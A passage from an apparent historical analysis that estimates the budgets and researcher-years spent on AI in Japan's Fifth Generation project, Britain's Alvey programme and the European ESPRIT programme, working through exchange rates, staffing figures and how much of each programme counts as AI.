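| Final | 1989–1991 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Extension | 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Follow-on project | 1993–1994 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The first four rows add up to ¥54.6 billion, which Kahaner rounds to ¥54 billion. MITI negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance one year at a time. Annual budgets are usually much closer to actual spending than a ten-year plan is, so the project probably spent nearly all of its budget.

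According to Cusumano, the government allocated ¥50 billion for ten years, half of MITI's original proposal, which had assumed that firms would contribute. The proposed ¥100 billion was worth about $400 million in 1982, at about 249 yen to the dollar. That may be the origin of the $400 million that The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to 'thinking' computer* still reported in 1986, when the government's ¥50 billion was worth about $300 million.

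Later announced figures were also too high. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that MITI would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992. At the 1989 exchange rate that is ¥33 billion, a third more than the ¥24.6 billion budgeted for those four fiscal years. A foreign observer who relied on press reports would have overestimated the project's budget throughout its life.

### A thousand researcher-years at $417,000

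Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and "around 100 young engineers". If 100 engineers worked for ten years, each researcher-year cost about $417,000. The average for American industry in 1991 was about $150,000, and even aircraft and missile companies spent less than half as much per researcher-year as the Japanese project.

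The numerator is the money for the whole project, but the denominator, 100 engineers, is roughly the staff of ICOT alone at its largest. Most of the other people worked at the manufacturers, which also built the machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page from Japan's computing society, lists five parallel computer models, the largest with 512 processors. Mitsubishi Electric manufactured an earlier series of single-processor workstations.

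Uchida's staffing table allows a better calculation:

| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | At ICOT | At subcontractors | Budget per person (¥ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 | 12.2 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 | 13.8 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 | 14.4 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 | 14.4 |

Including the subcontractors cuts the 1991 cost per person from ¥80 million to ¥12.2 million. The figures for 1992 are less reliable than the others because the staff was shrinking fast and Uchida's count for ICOT is from October, halfway through the year.

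Sigma, a MITI programme to standardise software tools, supports a figure of this size. It had about ¥25 billion for the five years from 1985. Cusumano counts about 50 engineers on loan to its central office and at least 300 at its contractors. These figures give at most ¥14.3 million per person per year. Sigma wasn't an AI project, but it was organised similarly to the Fifth Generation project, and it built no supercomputers.

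These costs are low by American standards. At the 1991 exchange rate of about 135 yen to the dollar, ¥12.2 million was $90,000. In 1989 MCC, a Texas research consortium of American companies, was spending $70 million a year on a staff of about 400, or $175,000 per person. Its spending per researcher was presumably higher, since some of the staff would not have been researchers.

Part of the gap may be real, since ICOT's staff were young and the manufacturers may have absorbed some overhead. But the ¥12.2 million also had to cover the parallel computers, which leaves surprisingly little for pay. More likely, some of the 500 worked on the project only part-time. Uchida describes them as "researchers, engineers and managers", and a manager at Fujitsu or Hitachi would have had other projects. The table shows how much difference part-time work makes.

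| Subcontractors' time on the project | Full-time equivalents, fiscal 1991 | Cost per researcher-year | In dollars at 135 yen | Researcher-years, 1982–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 590 | ¥12.2 million | $90,000 | 4,400 |
| Three-quarters | 465 | ¥15.5 million | $115,000 | 3,500 |
| Half | 340 | ¥21.2 million | $157,000 | 2,600 |

The last column is the ¥51 billion for 1982 to 1991 divided by the 1991 cost per person, plus the staff of 1992. This ignores rising pay. If the cost per person had risen by 3% a year, the early budgets would have paid for more people and the total would be about a tenth higher.

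The middle row seems the most reasonable, though the three-quarters figure is a guess. Its cost of $115,000 is almost the same as the American university cost for 1991, about $116,000, and the bottom row is close to the American industrial average. The standard costs therefore pass the test fairly well. If every subcontractor worked full time, the industrial average would be too high for Japan by a factor of about 1.7, a much smaller error than would come from using Ishikawa's 100 engineers.

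Some people contributed without appearing in any row. Before the project began, a committee of about a hundred members spent three years planning it and held more than a hundred meetings. ICOT also ran working groups where university and company researchers discussed particular topics. According to Bibel's *Evaluation Report*, "hundreds of young Japanese researchers" learned about the latest information technology through such links. Most of these contributors were learning from the project or advising it, so it would be wrong to count them as full-time staff.

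### Which exchange rate

Ishikawa's two sums imply a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. Another widely repeated pair, ¥57 billion and $320 million, implies a rate of 178, which is why its yen figure is larger than Ishikawa's but its dollar figure is smaller. The yen figures probably differ because they cover different periods. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) dates the end of the project to March 1995, which includes the follow-on years. Adding the follow-on project's ¥2.6 billion to the earlier total gives ¥57.2 billion.

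The market exchange rate changed too much during the project for a single rate to fit all of it. A dollar bought about 249 yen in 1982 and 238 in 1985. After the big industrial countries agreed in September 1985 to bring the dollar down, it fell to 168 yen in 1986 and 128 in 1988. Ishikawa's rate of 130 yen to the dollar is close to the rate at the end of the project, so it overstates the dollar value of what MITI spent at the beginning.

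| Method | Yen per dollar | Value of the project | Cost per person, fiscal 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate of 1982 | 249 | $217 million | $49,000 |
| Purchasing-power parity | about 200 | $270 million | $61,000 |
| Market rate of each year | 156 on average | $350 million | $90,000 |
| Ishikawa's rate | 130 | $417 million | $94,000 |

Converting each year's budget at that year's exchange rate is the best of the market-rate methods. The calculation here spreads each stage's budget evenly over its years, which is accurate enough for a total. However, the resulting dollar figures are a poor guide to growth. Average annual spending rose 2.6-fold in yen between the initial and final stages, but 4.5-fold in dollars. Most of the difference comes from changes in the exchange rate, not in the number of people working. A forecaster who uses growth rates, as Davidson does, should measure them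 in yen.

*Purchasing-power parity* is the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods and services would cost the same in both countries. For Japan it was around 200 yen to the dollar in the 1980s and changed slowly, so using it removes the jump after 1985. But the basket consists mainly of food, housing and transport, while a research project buys engineers and electronics. If the subcontractors spent three-quarters of their time on the project, a researcher-year cost ¥15.5 million in Japan, compared with about $150,000 in American industry. The parity for research was then about 103 yen to the dollar, roughly half the general rate.

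This difference matters to anyone who converts the budget into dollars and divides it by the American cost of a researcher. At $140,000 per researcher-year, the industrial average for 1988, the budget comes to about 1,900 researcher-years if converted at purchasing-power parity and 2,500 at year-by-year market rates. Both are below the lowest estimate from the staff figures. It is better to divide the budget in yen by the cost of a researcher in yen. Dollars are still useful for comparing budgets, and $350 million is the fairest figure for that.

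### Was it AI?

The project's central idea was that machine intelligence rests on logical deduction. Its researchers began with Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They then designed KL1, a related language for computers with many processors, and built parallel inference machines to run it. They measured the machines' speed in logical inferences per second, and the target for the final prototype was between 100 million and a billion.

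Whether this work was AI research depends partly on whether one accepts its central idea. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* calls logical inference with knowledge bases the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing. On that view, a machine that draws inferences faster is a more intelligent machine, or at least an essential part of one. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, was more careful in an interview quoted in Gaines's *Sixth Generation Computing*. He said that formal logic was "rather similar to the way man thinks" and the only solution available at the time, but that people needed to do more research on human thinking.

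Gaines, a computer scientist, concluded that ICOT's work on fast Prolog and database machines involved "no direct research on artificial intelligence". This is a fair description of the project's early years but fits the later ones less well. Gaines relied on an account from 1984, when the project was in its initial stage and its main product was a workstation. According to Cusumano's summary, American experts who reviewed the project up to 1987 credited its researchers with significant progress in speech and image processing, language translation and expert systems.

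The assessments that foreign scientists made of the finished project in 1992 can be used to support counting all of its budget as AI or only part of it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software together. If the two are inseparable, it makes little sense to divide the budget between AI and computing, and all of it should count. *FGCS Assessment*, by another evaluator, describes the technical results mainly as computer science, namely skill in writing software for machines with many processors and in using that power. Theorem proving is the only clearly AI topic in its list of good research directions.

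The evaluators' praise deserves some skepticism. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* says it invited overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and that the workshop was also a chance to thank them. Bibel, who called the project an "outstanding success", had known its leaders since 1979. These ties cast much less doubt on the evaluators' descriptions of what the researchers did than on their verdicts.

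Some of the later work was AI under any task-based definition. MGTP, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, settled some open problems in algebra during the follow-on project. Another, Helic-II, took the facts of a legal case and used the penal code and earlier cases to derive the judgments a court might reach. Kahaner's summary also covers a system for understanding natural language and research on how programs can form hypotheses or reason from incomplete knowledge.

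The parallel inference machines are harder to classify than ILLIAC IV or the Strategic Computing machines because they were designed for logic programming throughout. ICOT needed the follow-on project to get its software running on other computers. But the engineers who designed the machines' processors, operating system and memory were working on computer design, and probably few of them worked on how a machine should reason. The narrow estimate therefore excludes this design work, as it does for the United States, and the broad estimate includes everything.

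ICOT's research themes give a rough idea of the narrow share. The final stage had more than 50 themes, of which about 20 were parallel applications such as expert systems for scheduling. A few of these, including one for designing chips, were barely AI, but some of the basic research outside the 20 clearly was AI, so about 40% of the themes seem to qualify. That is probably an upper limit on the share for the whole project, because building computers costs more than writing a theorem prover and the earlier stages concentrated on machines and languages. A share of 30%, with a range from 20% to 40%, seems reasonable.

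| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| AI share | 30% (20% to 40%) | 100% |
| AI spending | ¥16 billion | ¥54 billion |
| Researcher-years, 1982–1992 | 1,050 (500 to 1,800) | 3,500 (2,600 to 4,400) |

The narrow estimate for ICOT's project is about half the middle estimate for Strategic Computing, although ICOT's is often remembered as the larger AI effort. The broad estimate fits better with how Japanese officials now see the project. *How AI Will Transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024), from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, describes the project as the start of the second AI boom and credits it with training many people.

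### Japanese AI research outside the famous project

MITI had funded AI research long before 1982. Its Pattern Information Processing project received about ¥22 billion over the ten years from 1971. According to Cusumano, the main aim was to get computers to recognise *kanji*, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, which were slow and awkward to type. The large manufacturers developed separate parts, and MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory combined them. The products that followed included machines that read addresses for the post office.

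Reading characters is a perception task, so much of this work counts as AI under the narrow definition, but the money also supported graphics displays, which do not. Japanese consumer prices rose by about 70% between the mid-1970s and 1991. If research costs rose at the same rate, a researcher-year in the middle of the project cost about ¥9 million, and ¥22 billion paid for about 2,400 researcher-years. If half of those went to recognition, the project supplied about 1,200 researcher-years of AI, slightly more than the narrow estimate for the Fifth Generation. The one-half share is a guess, and some of the work would have happened anyway because the companies mixed it with research they were already doing. Even so, a tally of Japanese AI research that starts in 1982 could leave out as much research as it includes.

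Other public money went to similar research while ICOT was at work. Tanaka and Kitsuregawa's *Research on a Large Scale Knowledge Information Processing System* describes a University of Tokyo project on inference machines and logic programming, which a government research grant supported from 1987 to 1990. Gaines mentions a further plan to study human intelligence through physiology, psychology and linguistics as well as computing, which the Japanese press called the "sixth generation". MITI had reportedly agreed to put $32 million into it over ten years as an extension of ICOT's work. The reported agreement is weak evidence that MITI spent the money, and any that passed through ICOT may already be in its budget.

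MITI's next large programme, Real World Computing, began in 1992 and addressed tasks poorly suited to strict logic, such as recognising patterns and learning from incomplete information. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, whose writer had spent a year reading the new programme's planning documents, notes that they resemble the Fifth Generation plan of ten years earlier. The Fifth Generation project's staff fell from 590 in fiscal 1991 to 260 in fiscal 1992. A measure of Japan's public AI effort that counted only this project would therefore show a steep fall in the year its successor started.

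## Britain's Alvey programme and money promised by industry

The Alvey Programme, Britain's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, relied on firms for £150 million of its £350 million budget, and nobody measured whether they paid it. Japan's manufacturers declined to fund the Fifth Generation project. If British firms did match their grants, about a fifth of Alvey's money went to AI under a narrow definition and a third under a broad one, enough to pay for roughly 1,500 and 2,600 researcher-years respectively.

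### A grant for half the cost

*Matched funding* is an arrangement in which the government and the participants, usually firms, share a project's cost. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, gives the terms that ministers announced in April 1983. Firms would do £300 million of research over five years, and the government would pay half. Universities would do another £50 million, and the government would pay for all of it. The total cost to the government was therefore £200 million. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with 61 people, divides this into £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million from the Science and Engineering Research Council, and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence.

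The committee that proposed the programme wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they thought firms paying only a tenth might do research for its own sake. Their decision cut the public contribution from £234 million to £200 million but left the planned amount of research unchanged. Measuring the plan by public money alone would therefore wrongly show a 15% cut in research.

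The £200 million was not all new money. Ministers told Parliament that it would "not add to existing allocations" over the period of the government's spending plans, so departments had to find it in their existing budgets. Some of it presumably came from other computing research, in which case the programme's budget overstates how much British public research grew in 1983.

### What the firms contributed

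Keliher compares the committee's plan with the position in June 1987. The sums are in millions of pounds.

| Technology | Plan | Total by June 1987 | Government | Firms (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced microchips | 115 | 132 | 74 | 58 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 54 | 33 | 21 |
| Large demonstrators | 58 | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Man-machine interface | 44 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems (IKBS) | 26 | 51 | 33 | 18 |
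| Communications | 19 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Education | 20 | | | |
| Total | 352 | 333 | 202 | 131 |

Keliher estimated the last column, rather than taking it from firms' accounts, by subtracting the research council's part from government funding and assuming that firms had matched the rest pound for pound. Keliher added that there was no way to prove or disprove the result. Even on this assumption, firms contributed £19 million less than the government had expected. The calculation implies that £71 million of public money needed no match, compared with the £50 million planned for universities.

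One project is a weak test of the assumption that industry matched its Alvey grants. The electronics company Plessey led the development of a word processor that would take dictation, and stopped work in 1987. Press reports at the time put the Alvey grants at £700,000 and Plessey's cost at £500,000, which is £200,000 short of a full match. But some of the grant money may have gone to the project's three universities, which did not have to match it, so Plessey may have paid its full share.

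Keliher calls the sums in the government column expenditure, but most of them must be commitments. A minister expected the industry department to spend £18 million on Alvey in 1985–86, £20.8 million in 1986–87 and £23 million in 1987–88 (Hansard, 1985). On those figures, the department would have needed to spend about £65 million before April 1985 to pay out its £110 million by June 1987, yet the programme announced its first major collaborative project only in April 1984. Officials had committed 90% of the public money within 21 months, and project teams then took years to spend it. One project began in February 1985 and was due to run until almost two years after the programme's official end.

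The programme would eventually have spent £333 million, or 95% of the headline figure, if every participant had kept its promises, but Plessey withdrew. Much of the research took place between 1985 and 1990, later than the budget suggests.

### Research that would have happened anyway

Even if a firm pays its half, it may do no more research than it would have done without the grant. *Additionality* is the extent to which a grant causes extra research. Cunningham and Gök, in *The Impact of Policies to Support Collaboration*, distinguish between extra spending on research (input additionality), extra results (output additionality) and lasting changes in how a firm works (behavioural additionality). Input additionality is the kind that affects researcher-years.

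If a project costs £1 million and the government pays £500,000, the amount of research the grant adds depends on what the firm would have done without it. The grant adds nothing if the firm would have done the whole project anyway, £500,000 if it would have spent only its own £500,000 on similar work, and the full £1 million if it would have done nothing. For Alvey's industrial projects as a whole, the extra research could therefore be worth anything from nothing to £262 million.

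According to Cunningham and Gök, the official evaluation, by research-policy groups at the universities of Manchester and Sussex, asked whether the programme had met its broad objectives and did not explicitly try to determine its impacts. It found that the benefits outweighed the costs for about three-quarters of the industrial teams. That is evidence that the research was useful, but firms are also more likely to pay for useful research themselves, so the finding does not settle whether they would have done the work without the programme.

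There are good reasons to doubt that all the work on microchips was new. In *The Alvey Programme*, a review of a memoir by the programme's director, Ostler (1990) quotes Bill Fawcett, who ran the microchip work. Fawcett argued that if Alvey was paying Plessey and GEC, another large electronics company, for "things they would not do anyway", then either Alvey or the companies had got something wrong. This is almost the opposite of the usual case for a research grant. Keliher found that about 40% of the projects in microchips and software engineering reported good commercial use less than three years into the programme, which suggests that many had started close to a product. Many of Keliher's interviewees in industry said they joined only projects that served their commercial interests.

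AI was probably different, because British firms had done so little of it. In November 1984 Brian Oakley, the programme's director, complained that the amount of industrial research into IKBS was "just too small". Firms doing so little AI research can't have had much that they would have done without the programme. Exceptions included two projects worth more than £280,000 to improve POPLOG, a programming system that Systems Designers was already selling around the world.

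Alvey's successor programme also provides evidence that the grants mattered. Ostler, who worked on it, reports that it had less than £60 million over three years, compared with Alvey's £200 million over five, and that it set stricter limits on paying firms. Firms' use of the money was disappointing. If they had wanted to do the research regardless, the stricter limits should have deterred fewer of them, although some may have turned to the European programme ESPRIT instead.

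Additionality, or whether the government's money led to research that firms would not otherwise have done, does not change a count of researcher-years, and neither does Goolsbee's correction for higher pay. It matters when assessing what the government's money achieved. It also matters when adding Alvey to a separate estimate of company research, because the firms' half of the programme could then be counted twice.

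### AI under another name

British officials had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" since James Lighthill's sceptical report of 1973. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and "robot-building", which was supposed to connect the other two. He supported the first two but criticised robotics and basic research on language. According to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK*, he thought significant achievements unlikely within 25 years. Leading British researchers disputed his categories and conclusions.

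*Lighthill 1973 Report*, a short account of the episode, describes a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the research council that paid for their work. The effect on spending is harder to establish because, as the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee found, governments of the period seem not to have kept comprehensive figures for information technology research, let alone AI. Research continued at some universities throughout, so British AI effort between 1973 and 1983 was low but not zero.

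By 1981 a group of leading academics wanted to revive the subject. Georghiou writes that they coined "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" to avoid both the taint of Lighthill's report and the term "expert systems", a looser label then in fashion. The new name covered knowledge-based systems, vision, speech and natural language, and logic programming.

Searching British budgets for "artificial intelligence" would therefore miss the largest AI programme the country had run. Searching for "IKBS" would find £51 million, but would miss the AI in the large demonstrators and the work on speech and images that Alvey funded under the man-machine interface. It would also include a good deal of computer design. After Alvey, responsibility for AI was split among several funding bodies, and no single label covers the spending.

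### How much of Alvey was AI

IKBS received twice what the committee had planned. One of Keliher's sources suggested that officials had moved money for AI work from the large demonstrators to IKBS. If so, part of the increase did not represent extra research.

The sums for IKBS also depend on what one includes. In 1986 its director, David Thomas, told a conference that Alvey had spent £43.3 million on it, while the official total that April was £33.9 million. Thomas had included £6.3 million for infrastructure and £2.5 million for management. By June 1987 a confidential report put the government's spending at £32.9 million:

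| Part of IKBS | Government money (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Computer architecture | 16.9 |
| Research on knowledge-based systems | 7.9 |
| Logic programming | 3.7 |
| Demonstrators | 3.1 |
| Publicity and training | 1.3 |

More than half of the money in Britain's AI line went to designing computers, including Alvey's most expensive project, the £16 million Flagship. The narrow estimate excludes computer architecture, as it did for the United States and Japan, which leaves £16 million of the government's IKBS spending.

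The man-machine interface covered research on how people and computers communicate. Ostler quotes Oakley's description of it as "something of a ragbag". By 1987 the government had put £11.1 million into the human interface, £6.5 million into displays, £9.4 million into images and £4.5 million into speech. Getting a computer to interpret a picture or a spoken sentence is AI under the task definition, so the £13.9 million for images and speech counts, but the money for displays does not.

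The large demonstrators were supposed to show what the new technologies could do together. There were five:

| Demonstrator | Estimated cost | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on social security benefits | £7 million | An expert system for the benefit rules |
| Word processor driven by speech | £7.5 million | Speech recognition |
| Design and manufacture of small machines | £8.9 million | Knowledge bases, alongside factory automation |
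| Information for mobile users | £7.5 million | Two of four parts, on traffic reports and electrical faults |
| Linking different makers' computers | £4 million from Alvey | None |

The first two were AI projects, and it seems fair to count half of the next two as AI, which gives a share of about 60%. But Plessey had used less than a fifth of the speech project's money when it withdrew, so the estimate here uses a share of one half. This adds £13 million of public money to the narrow estimate.

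### Two thousand participants

Converting these sums into researcher-years requires a British cost per researcher. Keliher mentions almost 2,000 participants in the "Alvey community". If all of them had worked full time for five years, the £350 million would come to £35,000 per researcher-year. But the 2,000 figure comes from a discussion of the programme's electronic mail service, for which only 600 people ever registered. It is not a staff count, and it probably includes managers and professors who worked on the programme only part-time. Cunningham and Gök's summary of the official evaluation reports more than 300 projects but gives no staff numbers.

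The American costs give another estimate. In 1986 a researcher-year cost about $98,000 in a university laboratory and $133,000 in industry. British income per head in the mid-1980s was roughly 55% of the American level at market exchange rates, and the gap in researchers' pay was probably similar. At about $1.50 to the pound, this gives £36,000 for a British university and £49,000 for a firm. Industrial projects took almost four-fifths of Alvey's money, so the average was about £45,000.

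At that cost, £333 million paid for 7,400 researcher-years, or about 1,500 people working full time for five years. That is consistent with 2,000 participants spending three-quarters of their time on Alvey. This match supports the estimate only weakly, because the number of participants is so doubtful.

A researcher-year could cost less on a university grant. One project, in which Cambridge University and the company High Level Hardware tried to adapt a computer for logical inference, had a budget of almost £130,000. If it was meant to employ its two known assistants for three years, each researcher-year cost about £22,000. British universities paid for professors and buildings out of a separate public grant, so the research council's money covered only part of the full cost. Dividing the council's money by £36,000 per researcher-year therefore undercounts the people at work.

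| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Government money for AI | £43 million | £73 million |
| Firms' money, if they matched it | £24 million | £42 million |
| Share of the £333 million | 20% | 35% |
| Researcher-years | 1,500 | 2,600 |
| Researcher-years from government money alone | 950 | 1,600 |

The broad estimate includes all the work on intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), all the demonstrators, and speech and images. Both estimates assume that firms divided their money in the same proportions as the government, although firms may have concentrated on computer architecture. The narrow total would be 1,900 researcher-years if each cost £35,000, or 1,000 if each cost £65,000. Leaving out the firms' money lowers the count by more than a third, so the firms' unrecorded contribution affects the estimate about as much as the uncertain cost of a researcher-year.

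### Very few researchers to hire

The narrow estimate implies that about 300 people worked on AI under Alvey in an average year. Britain had far fewer experienced AI researchers than that when the programme began. According to *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), a journal column summarising the consultant Erik Arnold's evaluation of IKBS for the programme, Britain had very few scientists who could do AI research when Japan announced its project, and probably only one university department that could.

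Yet 36 universities and polytechnics took part in IKBS, and by the 1985 Alvey conference officials had approved 72 of the 158 applications for its main research themes. Even if "very few" meant 50 people, most of the staff must have come from other fields or straight from a degree. Some probably changed subject when the money arrived, and a few may have continued much the same work under a new title. In image processing, several good researchers returned from the United States, which increased Britain's total but not the world's if they had been doing similar work there.

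Training researchers took much longer than committing money. Officials could commit most of the budget in 21 months, while a student who began a doctorate in 1983 would not normally have finished before 1986. A scheme that sent people, mainly from industry, to an AI centre for six months had trained 36 by May 1987, a total of 18 person-years of training. The programme needed about 300 researchers every year.

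The committee had planned to spend £20 million on education, but Keliher's table records no spending under that heading. The government paid for training through other budgets, and a minister described these measures as substantially more generous than the committee's proposals (Hansard, 1983). They seem to have been too small or too late to meet Alvey's needs. Georghiou reports that trouble recruiting and keeping staff held back progress, and that the programme itself did little to increase the supply of trained people. At Cambridge, the project with High Level Hardware ended after nine months because both assistants left.

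Equipment made the shortage worse. Oakley chose a new, untried GEC computer for bulk purchase for patriotic reasons, and later called the choice an expensive mistake. Ostler notes that IKBS researchers suffered more from it than software engineers did, but that nobody had worked out how many working years it wasted.

Arnold nevertheless judged IKBS a success. In a separate article, Arnold (1989) credits it with strengthening the body of academic researchers and starting to build AI skills in industry. This may have been the most useful thing the money could buy for a programme that began with so few specialists. But it also means that people still learning the subject worked many of Alvey's researcher-years, so an average researcher-year probably produced less research than one at an established American laboratory.

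## ESPRIT and the problem of counting the same work twice

ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme, was several times larger than Alvey, the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing combined. From 1984 to 1998 it cost about 11 billion ECU, assuming firms and universities paid their half. Perhaps a tenth of that went to AI under the narrow definition, enough for roughly 8,000 researcher-years. Many participants also held national grants, so adding ESPRIT's budget to those of national programmes risks counting some work twice.

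### Four phases and two halves

The ECU was a basket of the Community members' currencies, worth about two German marks. Its value rose from about $0.79 in 1984 to $1.18 in 1988.

The second phase of ESPRIT was more than twice as large as the first, although their published budgets are almost equal. A British minister told Parliament that the first phase would cost 1,500 million ECU over five years, half of it from the Community (Hansard (1984)). The second-phase budget of 1,600 million ECU in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 11 April 1988 concerning the European strategic programme* (1988) covered only the Community's half. In *EC Research Funding in Robotics*, Robrock, a Commission official, gives a total of 4.7 billion ECU for the two phases, which is twice the Community's combined contribution of 750 million and 1,600 million.

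| Phase | Dates | Community (million ECU) | Participants, if they paid half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984–1988 | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Second | 1987–1992 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Third | 1990–1994 | 1,230 | 1,230 | 2,460 |
| Fourth | 1994–1998 | 1,911 | 1,911 | 3,822 |
| All | | 5,491 | 5,491 | 10,982 |

The third-phase figure is a planned amount. West Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung (1990), told its parliament that ESPRIT would get 23.7% of a 5.2 billion ECU research budget. Two rounds of new projects account for about two-thirds of ESPRIT's share. The first gave 452 million ECU to 312 projects, according to the European Commission's *Specific research and technological development programme in the field of information technology* (1992). The second had a target of 387 million ECU for 202 projects, according to *New ESPRIT projects plus results of ESSI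 call*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. The fourth-phase figure is the sum of the amounts for eight areas in CORDIS's *Specific research and technological development programme in the field of information technologies*.

The participants' column is calculated from the funding rule, as firms' money was in the Alvey estimate. It is slightly too high because participants did not match the Commission's staff and administrative costs, which came to 102 million ECU in the second phase.

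### Where the AI was

In the first phase, most AI research came under Advanced Information Processing, one of five areas. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* describes the area's aim as moving industry from data processing to "knowledge processing systems". A table in Ringrose's *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (1994), a doctoral thesis on British policy towards ESPRIT, lists 51 of the phase's 226 projects (23%) under this area. But the 51 include projects to design computer architectures and exclude work on robots and machine vision, which came under manufacturing.

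The second phase merged the five areas into three and spread AI among them. Knowledge engineering and signal processing, which included images and the human voice, became two of the four topics in information processing. "Artificial intelligence and cognitive science" moved to basic research, which had only about 65 million ECU. The budget gives figures only for whole areas, so the next table is based on the assumption that the topics within each area received equal sums.

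| What counts as AI in the second phase | Community money (million ECU) | Share of 1,600 million |
|---|---|---|
| The basic research topic named AI | 16 | 1% |
| The same, plus knowledge engineering | 124 | 8% |
| The same, plus half of signal processing and the AI part of robotics (narrow) | 196 | 12% |
| All of these topics in full, plus computer architecture (broad) | 371 | 23% |

A search of the budget for "artificial intelligence" would find about a twelfth of the AI in the narrow estimate. The assumption of equal sums could easily be wrong. The Bundesregierung counted 73 basic research projects, 45 of them in computer science, including AI. Even if all 45 were AI, the narrow share would rise by less than two percentage points, so how the much larger information processing budget is divided matters more.

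The fourth phase had no area named after AI. The nearest topics were techniques for extracting knowledge from databases, intelligent control in factories, and long-term research, which had a budget of 191 million ECU and no fixed subjects. Halving the earlier shares, to 6% and 12%, seems reasonable but is a guess.

### Classifying projects one by one

A better estimate would come from classifying every project and adding up the money. CORDIS keeps records of individual projects, but these can lack cost figures. The record for a second-phase project led by the French computer maker Bull has "no data" for both the total cost and the Community's contribution, so the project can be counted but not included in a spending total.

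The table below classifies two small samples: the 25 projects on robots and factory equipment that Robrock describes, and 24 results that the Commission chose to publicise in its 1992 report and in CORDIS's *ESPRIT Report 1993/94*. A project counts as AI if its main aim fits the narrow definition used for the other programmes. It counts as partly AI if AI was one component, or if the project built a tool or computer for AI work.

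| | Robotics projects | Publicised results |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 (seven on vision, two on mobile robots) | 0 |
| Partly AI | 11 (manipulators, welding robots, sensor systems) | 4 |
| Not AI | 5 | 20 |
| Share if only clear AI counts | 36% | 0% |
| Share if partly AI counts as half | 58% | 8% |
| Share if any AI content counts | 80% | 17% |

The welding robots show why the middle category, "partly AI", is necessary. One project built a sensor that followed the seam between two pieces of metal and a controller that moved the robot along it. Finding the seam is perception, but much of the rest is ordinary machine control. Among the publicised results, the hardest to classify is SYNAPSE, a Siemens computer for running neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain). It counts as partly AI here because the engineers were designing a computer, although its only purpose was AI. The other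 three publicised results in this category are a tool for building decision systems, a method of proving software correct, and a network of "intelligent" sensors for power stations and chemical plants. The sensor network project is in both samples.

Neither sample represents ESPRIT as a whole. Robrock chose projects relevant to robotics, where AI is common, and the Commission chose successes, most of them products or standards, which basic AI research rarely produced within a few years. The samples are more useful for showing how much the AI share depends on the counting rule. In robotics, changing the rule raises the share from 36% to 80%, without any disagreement about what the researchers did. The narrow estimate for the second phase uses the middle figure of 58% for robotics.

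### Three thousand researchers

According to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*, the agreement on the second phase secured the immediate future of 3,000 researchers and 200 projects from the first. If all 3,000 had worked full time for five years, the 1,500 million ECU would have paid for 15,000 researcher-years at 100,000 ECU each. That is about $97,000 at the average exchange rate for 1984 to 1988, close to the American university cost for 1986 and well below the industrial cost of $133,000.

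The agreement with American costs is encouraging, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. The 3,000 were at work near the end of the phase, after the programme had grown to its full size. Some of them probably also worked on other projects, as the engineers at ICOT's subcontractors seem to have done. Veronesi (1983) reviewed the plan for the European Parliament in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy, Research* and expected staffing to peak at 1,967 working years annually.

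| Basis for the first phase | Researcher-years | Cost of each (ECU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people, full time for five years | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| German government's cost per working year | 12,000 | 125,000 |
| The planned maximum, in all five years | 9,800 | 153,000 |
| Steady growth from zero to 3,000 people | 7,500 | 200,000 |

The figure in the last row is hard to believe, since it is more than even American aircraft companies spent. The second row is the most useful because the German federal government chose its rate, 250,000 marks per working year, as an average cost of a job on such projects and used it to estimate how many jobs ESPRIT paid for.

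Those job figures can't be compared directly between phases. The same method gives 2,400 jobs across the Community for the first phase, and the Bundesregierung gives 5,100 for the second. The number doubled because the Bundesregierung spread the first phase's money over five years and the second's over two and a half, the average project length. The amount of money was almost the same, because officials had committed only half of the second-phase budget by then. In researcher-years, the two figures are 12,000 and 12,800.

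The estimates below use 125,000 ECU per researcher-year for the first two phases, rising to 150,000 for the third and 165,000 for the fourth to allow for higher pay and prices. They apply the second phase's AI shares to the first and third phases.

| Phase | AI researcher-years, narrow | AI researcher-years, broad |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Second | 3,100 | 5,900 |
| Third | 2,000 | 3,800 |
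| Fourth | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| All | 7,900 | 15,300 |

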